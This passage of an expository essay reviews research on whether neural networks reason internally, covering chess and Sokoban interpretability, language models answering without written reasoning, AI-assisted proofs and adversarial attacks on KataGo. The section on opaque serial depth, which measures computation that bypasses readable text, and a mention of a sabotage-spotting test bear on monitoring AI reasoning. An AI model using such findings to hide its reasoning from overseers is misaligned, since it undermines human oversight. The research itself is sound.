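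The override looks like excessive caution. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead, even though its own value output was higher for the position after the winning move in 97 percent of cases. Leela's training targets also favored the winning move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates those targets, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1 percent of its visits.

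They then added a fixed correction to the activations near the end of the network, which made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this correction, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent.

The same correction also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which is odd if it only removes an override. It may simply make the network favor riskier moves, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices. In whole games, removing the last layer lowers the network's tournament rating by about 600 points. Miłosz and colleagues found that the newer Chessformer network ranked the winning move second in 71 percent of the puzzles it failed, which is consistent with an override but doesn't prove one.

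*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, from April 2026, examines one failure of that newer network in detail. The researchers approximated each layer with a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to simple chess facts, such as an enemy rook covering a certain square.

In the position they chose, White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects the queen there. The network gave this move only 28.8 percent and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8 percent. That is a rare mistake for this network, which almost always finds a mate in one. Three interventions changed the probability of the checkmate:

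| Change to the activations | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Strongly suppress the features that carry the bishop's control to h7 | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as covered by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The first two interventions show that the network takes account of which pieces attack and defend a square, as a model of the position would. The third is stranger because the g2 pawn plays no part in the checkmate. The researchers trace its effect to the weight the network gives to defending its own side, which again looks like too much caution.

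They also compared the 100 features that mattered most for each of the network's two top-ranked moves in many positions. On average the two sets overlapped by 7.05 percent, or about 13 shared features. The network therefore seems to evaluate rival moves largely in parallel. This does not show that it searches, because those features could all describe the current board. The detailed case also involves a mate in one, which needs hardly any look-ahead, and the study covers only one network.

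### Plans for pushing boxes

The best evidence for a learned model comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving them the rules or a planning procedure. Their standard network runs three layers three times before each action and keeps a memory from one action to the next, so it falls somewhere between the strong and weak versions of the functions-suffice view.

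The network solved 99 percent of new levels, compared with 84 percent for a network designed to simulate possible futures. When it had to wait for up to ten steps before its first action, it solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost only 3.5 percent of its performance on levels with seven. Explicit search still helped on the hardest levels. A related network solved 80 percent of them in under 48 minutes of testing, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94 percent but took ten hours.

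Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, including the ability to benefit from more time, so their tests couldn't show what the network computed during that time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the activations inside a network of the same design. For each square, a probe predicted the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off it. With 32 activations per square and five possible predictions, the probe needed only 160 weights. Its predictions for the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the network had extra time before moving.

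To test whether the network follows these routes, they built levels with a short and a long way to the goal. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short way, and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long way. When they made these changes in the most successful layer, the player took the long way in 98.8 percent of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. With random changes of similar size, the rates were only 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

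In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied another network of this design and could predict at least 90 percent of its box moves 50 steps in advance. The network sometimes moves in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of these early circles, so the network was apparently using them to gain time to plan.

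A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number means roughly "push right from here", or the same for another direction. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing only 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

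The network builds a plan a few squares at a time. If it plans to push a box right from one square, its weights activate "right" on the next square too, because that is where the box will be. It also extends the plan backwards from the target in the same way. A wall produces negative numbers, which travel back along the route and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it. If two routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the other. Nobody programmed this process, and part of it is a model of the game, since the weights encode where each push leads.

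It is less clear whether this is also a search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network doesn't evaluate several plans and choose the best. The later work found competing routes, but the one that connects a box to a target first usually wins. Short routes usually connect first, although the network doesn't record how long they are.

### How much of a model this is

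If a programmer had written the same steps for extending a route, backing up from a wall and choosing between alternatives, most people would call the program a planner. So a fitted function can contain a model and reason with it, at least in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network planning in levels where walls appear and disappear, so it passes a small version of Pearl's roadworks test. It learned from rewards alone, whereas the Leela networks learned from the results of a search, so their look-ahead may partly be a copy of that search.

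Supporters of the models-needed view can still point to how narrow these abilities are. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the Sokoban network's output stage so it could play on larger boards. It then solved long zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15, but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however long it waited. It solved 64 of 484 ordinary levels that were both wider and taller than its training boards. In chess, look-ahead fades by about the seventh move, and a fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps a network can compute in one pass.

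The Sokoban network's procedure seems to be more general than its scores indicate. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend a route, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. The method for building routes still worked, but training had set its strength for small boards. An ordinary route-finding program doesn't need such an adjustment for larger boards.

A change of rules would be a harder test than a bigger board. If the player could pull boxes as well as push them, the network would presumably need more training, like the function fitted to the 21-stone game, because its knowledge of pushing is spread over many weights that it also uses to build the plan. Cruz suggests trying chess networks on slightly modified rules, which would help show whether a network can adapt its model of the game or has one that works only for the game it has practised.

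## Language models with and without written reasoning

A language model can do more computation on a question by writing out its reasoning before answering, whereas a chess network needs an added search program to do more. Comparing the same model's scores with and without written reasoning is a good way to estimate how much of the reasoning it can do in a single pass.

### A hundred layers or a million

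A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the same network again on the longer text. If someone asks for 17 × 24, the model might write "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", then "340 + 68 = 408". Each line needs only a small calculation because the model can use the results already written. If the model has to write only the answer, it must do almost all of this work before the first digit appears.

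*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that these steps come from ordinary next-word prediction and that a few words in the prompt can trigger them. In a 2022 experiment by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, a model solved 17.7 percent of arithmetic word problems when it answered directly, and 78.7 percent when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". Adding "Don't think. Just feel." instead hardly improved the model's score.

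Suppose a network has 100 layers, each of which uses the output of the one before. An immediate answer can depend on a chain of at most 100 layer computations. If the network first writes 10,000 tokens, each can depend on the previous one, so the chain can include at most 100 × 10,000, or one million, layer computations. The useful part of the chain will be shorter, since many of the tokens will be words like "so" and "the" that don't advance the calculation.

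The chain can only get this long by going through the text. The network also stores its activations for earlier tokens and can look them up later, but each layer can only look up what the layer below it produced, so information that travels this way passes through at most 100 layers, however many tokens there are. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures this limit as the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. For the example network it is about 100, even while the network writes its 10,000 tokens. The text also carries little information per token, at most 17.6 bits with a vocabulary of 200,000, whereas the activations for a single token consist of thousands of numbers.

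### How hard a problem a model can solve at once

In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, gave language models competition mathematics problems and let them write only the answer. Greenblatt expressed the results as a time horizon, the time a typical contestant needs for problems the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the best models' horizon had been doubling about every nine months. Claude estimated the contestants' times, so the absolute numbers are fairly imprecise.

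The horizon rose sharply nine months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. That increase is about 3.1 doublings, which would have taken 28 months at the earlier rate. The institute warns that the figure for Astra may be too high if some of the problems appeared in Astra's training.

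*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ("CoT" means chain of thought) evaluates Astra on 37 tests, most of which allow an answer of only one token. The table compares some of Astra's scores with those of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Test, answered immediately | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
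| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract patterns | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The researchers had trouble turning these scores into a single horizon. Astra got at least 98 percent on ten of the tests, and the usual method gives 2.5 hours, with a very large margin of error. When they added ten hypothetical tests with problems that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on them, they got 19 minutes. Their guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A reader reasonably objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on such tests.

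Even the lower figure is easy to misread. The curve behind it is roughly

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.55)

where t is the time in minutes that a person needs and P is the chance that Astra answers correctly, after an adjustment for lucky guesses. At 18.7 minutes P is 50 percent by definition. For problems that take a person an hour it is still 34 percent, but for problems of a minute and a half it is only 80 percent. So a model with a 19-minute horizon gets one in five of the short problems wrong. The horizons for individual tests also range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of spotting sabotage, and the median is only two or three minutes.

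The jump in mathematics from 39 to 77 percent is the best evidence so far from language models for the strong version of the functions-suffice view. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so we can't say how much larger Astra is, but the jump looks like more than the few extra steps that the models-needed view allows. Sudoku and KenKen fit the models-needed view much better. People solve them by trying a number, following the consequences, and erasing it if it leads to a contradiction. Sudoku generalized to grids of any size is as hard as the 3-SAT puzzles in Selman and Kautz's argument, while a competition problem often has a trick that a well-trained network might recognize at once.

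Part of Astra's remaining trouble with mathematics seems to come from having too little room to compute before it answers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing on common tests from meaningless filler text before the answer, though small networks could learn to use filler on some specially designed tasks. Greenblatt found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from about 45 to 51 percent. Putting the numbers from 1 to 500 after the problem raised Astra's score from 77 to about 89.5 percent.

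As in the padding theorems, the filler tokens give the network more room to compute but don't lengthen the chain of layers. So on more than half of the problems Astra had missed, the chain was apparently long enough already. But on a test of strategic reasoning, ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

### Joining facts together

A model can sometimes solve a mathematics problem by a shortcut, so researchers also use questions whose steps are known in advance. To work out which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model has to recall the year and then the host, but it might instead answer "United States" because that country often appears near her name. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions where the name and the answer might have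 appeared together in training. When the best models could recall each fact separately, they combined the two about 80 percent of the time if the first fact was a country, but only 5 percent of the time if it was a year.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out shortcuts by teaching models, including GPT-4o, invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning first, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, which a memorized answer can't explain.

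In January 2026, Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions, and that no model did much better than chance on four-step questions. GPT-4 had correctly answered about 10 percent of two-step questions.

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on longer chains. One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions describe that city more and more indirectly. The step counts below include each recalled fact and the counting of the letters.

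| How the question describes the city | Steps | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The test was small and informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per question, but Subramani made up many of the questions, so the models can't have memorized the answers to those. Accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as the models-needed view predicts. Within one generation of models, the length at which accuracy collapses has risen from about three steps to about six, as the strong version predicts. Six steps is still very few, and Subramani thinks a person who knows the facts would need less than two minutes.

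Neither model deciphered a short coded message from a worked example. OpenAI had used the same message in September 2024 to introduce o1, which solved it by reasoning in writing. Although the solution has been online since then, Astra failed all 20 times when it had to answer immediately.

It isn't clear why Astra is so much better at this than its predecessor. One possible reason is looping, which means sending activations through the same layers more than once in a single pass. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* by Raschka recounts a report by the news site The Information that Astra does this, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. A small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, uses its 22 layers twice, so it performs 44 layer computations in sequence. But OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which seems too small a difference to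 explain such a jump.

Subramani suggests that looping helps for another reason. To combine two facts, a network has to recall the first in time to look up the second. If the layers that store the second fact come early, the network may recall the first too late to use them. A second run through the layers gives it another chance to look up the second fact. *Hopping Too Late*, a 2024 paper by Eden Biran and colleagues, offers some support for this. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one could correct up to 66 percent of a model's wrong answers to two-step questions. Raschka thinks that Astra does use looping, but that better training and data explain most of its strength.

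### A product that has to answer in one pass

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, takes a situation, a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability without writing any text. It does this in one forward pass, which takes about a fifth of a second. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, tested it on logs of several people joining and leaving projects. Jev was always right about what happened on a particular day, but its accuracy fell to between 53 and 80 percent, depending on the length of the log, when it was asked which projects someone belonged to after sixteen changes.

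Jev couldn't reliably keep one person's changes apart from similar entries about other people. When the researchers deleted everyone else's entries, it answered every question correctly, so sixteen changes were not too many for a single pass. On logs of moderate length, Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, got 77 percent of the sixteen-change questions right in one pass and all of them with written reasoning.

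The researchers also collected 738 real decisions, such as applying a company's rules to a customer's case. Jev was right on 97.5 percent of those that Qwen could solve in one pass, but on only 74 percent of the others. This comparison is somewhat biased against Jev, because the second group contains only questions that another one-pass system had missed. Clearer evidence is that Jev's accuracy fell from 99 percent on questions that took Qwen fewer than 250 tokens of reasoning to 50 percent on those that took more than 4,000.

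Starting from a network that had already learned to reason in writing made little difference. Of two versions of a similar open model, the one built on such a network scored 87.4 percent and the other scored 87.2 percent. At least at this size, learning to reason in writing doesn't automatically improve a network's immediate answers.

### Taking the written steps away

Training on written reasoning can improve the answers a model gives without it, if the training is designed for that purpose. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber taught multiplication to GPT-2 Small, a network with only 12 layers. At first the training examples included all the intermediate products and sums. The researchers then deleted these steps a few tokens at a time and kept training, until only the question and the answer remained. The network could then multiply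 nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy. When they trained it only on questions and answers, it failed with numbers longer than four digits.

The answer can have 18 digits, so the network makes many passes to write it, but it no longer writes the intermediate steps. In 2025 Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues examined a small network that had learned four-digit multiplication in this way. The network stored the products of pairs of digits and retrieved them when it needed them for later digits of the answer. A network trained only on answers never learned to do this.

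This is probably the clearest example of a function that is small enough for reasoning but that ordinary training fails to find. It supports the strong version's claim about size, and suggests that a network could learn such functions by first reasoning in writing and then being trained to answer without it. As with parity, though, a person or a model has to supply the right steps first.

### What models can do when they write

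With written reasoning, the best models now get nearly everything right on tests meant to stay hard for years. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, reports that the model scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, compared with 83.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the scores in the announcement fit a set of 41 problems, so Astra probably missed just one. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, normally lets models write and run Python during the test. If OpenAI did the same, the score is for a hybrid system.

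Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions for which Tycho builds an explicit program, while its predecessor scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI changed two settings in the software that connects the model to the games, and says it didn't choose them with this test in mind. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, says Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. Astra apparently had no modelling or search procedure like Tycho's built around it, so this is an impressive result for the weak version of the functions-suffice view. However, a model that can write code could also write a program like Tycho's for itself.

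*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested the model Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than three dollars. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. Since the problems were unpublished, Astra can't simply have reproduced answers from its training data.

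All these tasks have features of high-level reasoning, but the model could write thousands of tokens before it answered, so the results provide little evidence about what it can do in a single forward pass.

### Who did what in two famous proofs

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid of the right size has slightly more such pairs than any fixed multiple of n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

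People seem to have supplied the question and checked the answer, while the model found the argument. If it did so in text, without other tools, this is about the strongest evidence the weak version could have. It would still be useful to know how many attempts OpenAI ran.

Human and AI contributions are harder to separate in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line, and this controls how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that near the end "Claude far outpaced me". The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks. A version of 76,000 lines followed within a week, and the mathematician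 Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks.

Claude almost certainly used Lean's error messages to repair the proof many times before it was finished. Lean rejects a proof with a single wrong line, and even if Claude had written 9,999 of every 10,000 lines correctly at the first attempt, 1,700 lines would have been wrong. Lean also has built-in routines that fill in small steps, such as rearranging an inequality. The proof is therefore the work of a hybrid system guided by a human.

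But an error message only shows that a step doesn't follow; it doesn't provide new ideas about prime numbers. Those came from Alpöge and Claude, though nobody has published a precise account of who had which. Supporters of the models-needed view can fairly claim that a proof of this length became trustworthy only because an explicit procedure checked every line, but it is much harder to argue that the network contributed only perception.

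A model's contribution is sometimes easier to see in how much it improves a known result. In 2013 and 2014, mathematicians proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this number to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra has since helped lower it to 186.

### AlphaProof, a hybrid by design

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, joined a network to Lean much more rigidly. The network reads an unfinished Lean proof, suggests possible next steps, and estimates how far the proof is from complete. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's tries the suggestions, and Lean carries out each step and returns what remains to be proved. The network learned from about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematics. For each of the hardest problems,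 AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one. People first had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean, and the program took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, Gemini Deep Think, working in ordinary language, solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit.

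In AlphaProof, a program outside the network decides which line of argument to follow and when to abandon it. A reasoning model makes these decisions in its own text. When it also uses Lean, the system is still a hybrid, but its explicit part is mainly a checker, while AlphaProof's includes both a search and a checker. Darwiche's colleagues would have expected the search to be the last part a learned function could replace.

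### Go and chess in words

Board games are a useful test of whether written reasoning can do the same job as a separate search, which is known to add hundreds of rating points in these games. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained a general language model to play Go. They had KataGo analyze 10 million positions by search, and used a fixed template to turn its candidate moves, continuations and winning chances into text. They trained the model on this text together with written reasoning about mathematics and code. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly and for estimating the winning chances accurately.

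The result, LoGos, generates explanations of its moves in ordinary language. Its output for one position describes the fighting in each corner, evaluates a move on the right side, and selects a different one because White already has stones nearby. On a test of 1,000 positions, the 7-billion-parameter version chose an acceptable move 88.1 percent of the time. Three general models from late 2024 and early 2025 scored far lower, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 34.3 percent, o1-mini at 27.3 and DeepSeek-R1 at 17.6.

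The test is lenient because it accepts as correct any move on KataGo's list of candidates, which can have ten entries. A small Go network that imitates beginners scores 67.4 percent. The test alone couldn't support the researchers' rating of LoGos as comparable to human professionals, but they also based that rating on games against other programs.

Of the three general models, DeepSeek-R1 was the best at competition mathematics and the worst at Go. Skill at written reasoning was of little use without knowledge of the game, which LoGos got from KataGo's search. LoGos plays without a search program, so it supports the weak version. Comparing LoGos with and without its written analysis would show whether the writing improves its moves or mostly describes a choice the network could have made in one pass.

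General models are still weak at chess. *ChessBench* (2026), a July summary of results from the website of the same name, puts the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an Elo rating of 1,149, and GPT-5.5 at 1,119. Both ratings are about the level of a casual player. The models also make illegal moves, such as moving a bishop through a pawn. The site calculates a legality score by multiplying the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the best score, 0.915, so at most 8.5 percent of its games contained an illegal move. For OpenAI's older o3, the maximum was 28.4 percent.

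The summary, credited to Claude.ai, concludes that language models have no adequate internal model of the board, but the numbers don't quite support this. If a game has 40 moves per side, a model that finishes 91.5 percent of its games without an illegal move makes one in about 450 moves. That would be very hard without keeping track of the pieces somehow. The illegal moves are better compared to the carrying slips in long addition, because they come from a procedure that mostly works but isn't dependable enough for a whole game.

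In another result on the site, a version of Claude Opus made legal moves only 8 percent of the time, but 73 percent of the time when it was given a list of the legal moves. An ordinary program can produce that list almost instantly with a few lines of code, so a hybrid gains a lot here from a very small explicit part.

These ratings predate Astra's release. Astra scores 78 percent on chess puzzles without any writing, compared with 34 percent for GPT-5.5, which suggests that it would play considerably better, though puzzle scores are a poor guide to strength in whole games. Chessformer reaches a rating of 2,374 among programs in a single pass with 191 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading language model. The rating scales differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of 1,200 points, so the language models' weak chess can't be due to their networks being too small. Chessformer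 receives the position itself and trains only on chess, whereas a language model learns the game as one subject among thousands.

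## How learned functions fail on unfamiliar cases

Anyone who plays a few ordinary games of chess against a language model will notice that it makes illegal moves, but KataGo's worst weakness went unnoticed for years because it hardly ever matters in ordinary Go. Darwiche wanted to know what happens to learned functions when the measures of success get stricter, and one of the strictest measures is an opponent who studies a single program to find its mistakes.

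### Loops of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group without two eyes has to escape or capture its attackers before they finish surrounding it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat one KataGo network. By playing the network repeatedly, the program learned to lead KataGo into building a large group of stones that forms a loop around some of the program's stones. The program then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, often until one move before the capture.

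| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker otherwise plays Go so badly that it loses even to amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the trick from the attacker's game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, whereas Shin Jin-seo took a two-stone head start against KataGo in 2026.

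Search reduced the weakness but did not remove it, probably because the search evaluates the last position on each line with the same network that misjudges loops. Capturing a loop can take dozens of moves, so on most lines the loop is still standing at the end, and the network rates it as safe. The explicit parts of the program, the rules and the search, work correctly, but the hybrid still makes this error because its learned part does.

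Someone who thinks reasoning needs explicit models could reply that more of the program should be explicit. In 1976 David Benson published an exact procedure for deciding whether a group is safe even if its owner never plays another move, and it works for groups of any shape, including loops. But few groups in the middle of a game are that safe, and nobody has a fast, exact procedure for the rest.

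### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting a small share of the program's practice games (0.08 percent at first) from positions with loops. This worked well against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against networks trained this way, and it won 47 percent of games when the network used 4,096 visits per move.

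The same thing happened with later versions. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a retrained attacker won 65 percent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. Wu added more positions, but Tom Tseng and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then trained another attacker that used a longer, larger loop. It beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

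Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. With some search, the final defender nearly always beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but it lost 42 percent of its games to the newest one, even with 65,536 visits. An attacker trained separately, with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits. More search helped a great deal against this attacker, which won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, according to *Iterated adversarial training*.

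The third defence was to use a transformer instead of a convolutional network, the type KataGo used at the time. Most layers in a convolutional network combine information only from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local procedure for judging whether a group is alive, which then fails on large groups. A transformer's layers can directly combine information from any points on the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer to play Go, and it won two of three games against professionals.

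The original attacker had not been trained against the transformer network, yet it won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it shouldn't win any games against a professional-level player. After further training, it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand. So the convolutional design can't be the only cause of the weakness. The researchers now suspect self-play, in which both players have the same weakness and neither learns to exploit it.

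Alternating convolutional and transformer layers may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues tested this design in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), starting 720 games from positions that already contained a loop. The original attacker succeeded in 24 percent of them, compared with 70 percent against a purely convolutional network. However, they didn't test an attacker trained against the new design, and every earlier defence had also looked effective until someone trained an attacker against it.

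In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026), Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of these positions correctly, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. KataGo's official transformer networks came out that summer. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the analysis service AI Sensei promises fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against a newly trained attacker.

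### A missing rule or missing examples

Wu thinks the cause is partly a lack of examples, since loops are very rare in practice games. He also describes a rule of thumb that works for ordinary groups but fails for loops. Under this rule, an eye is false, meaning that its owner may have to fill it in, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In an ordinary group, the stones around such an eye aren't securely connected. In a loop they can be connected the long way round, so two eyes that look false may both be real.

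People also fall for this at first. According to Wu, they usually understand it soon after someone explains it, while a network needs examples of nearly every variation, and loop size, eyes and surrounding groups combine in too many ways to cover. Tseng and colleagues similarly report that their attackers' variations differ only slightly to a person's eye and are about equally easy to defend against.

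The comparison with people is somewhat unfair because the attackers trained for thousands of games against an opponent that couldn't learn from its losses. A person who lost twice to the same trick would change how they played. Nobody can search for a professional player's weaknesses in the same way, so we don't know how many such blind spots people have.

Still, the repeated failures after retraining suggest that KataGo lacks a general rule for when a group is alive. If it had lacked only examples, a few thousand loops of various kinds should have been enough. One of the transformer's games against the professionals is a clearer case of missing examples. *Vision transformer*, another page of the same project, describes how Ryan Li beat the transformer with a complicated opening called the flying dagger. KataGo had also struggled with that opening until it trained on specially made positions,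 which the transformer had never seen. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, and the transformer won.

### Taxi routes with detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of Pearl's point about maps and lists of turns. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Each example gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north, north-east, east", but no map.

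A network trained on shortest routes gave a valid route for 99 percent of new pairs of places, and 97 percent of its routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours on this network and on another trained on random walks through the city. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked least likely. The table gives the share of valid routes.

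| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

The drop from 99 to 66 percent is worse than it looks. The shortest routes in the training data have about 38 turns on average, so with a 1 percent chance per turn, roughly

0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68

or 68 percent of rides have no detour at all. That is almost exactly the share of rides the network completed. It seems to have failed nearly every time someone pushed it off its route even once, although all the streets were still open, which makes the test easier than Pearl's roadworks.

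Even the network trained on random routes did poorly on another test. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, any continuation possible after one must be possible after the other. The network followed this rule only about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

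Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside that second network. They could read the taxi's current position from the activations with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of the intersections. They also edited the activations to indicate a different intersection, one move from the goal. For 94 percent of the intersections they tested, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position in more than half of the trials. Given a position and a legal turn, a probe identified the next intersection in 89 percent of cases.

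The network's mistakes came from errors in tracking its position on this map. It represents 4,516 intersections in a space of about 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only there. The correct signal was weakest late in rides that were still far from their destination, a situation that made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of one test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the success rate with frequent detours rose from 63 to 72 percent.

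The same method could reliably read only 12.7 percent of intersections from the activations of the network trained on shortest routes. This network was also smaller, but size can't explain the difference, because a full-sized one trained on slightly varied shortest routes reached just 17.1 percent. Training on shortest routes produced no usable map, whereas the other kind of training data produced a good one that the network sometimes uses incorrectly in rare situations.

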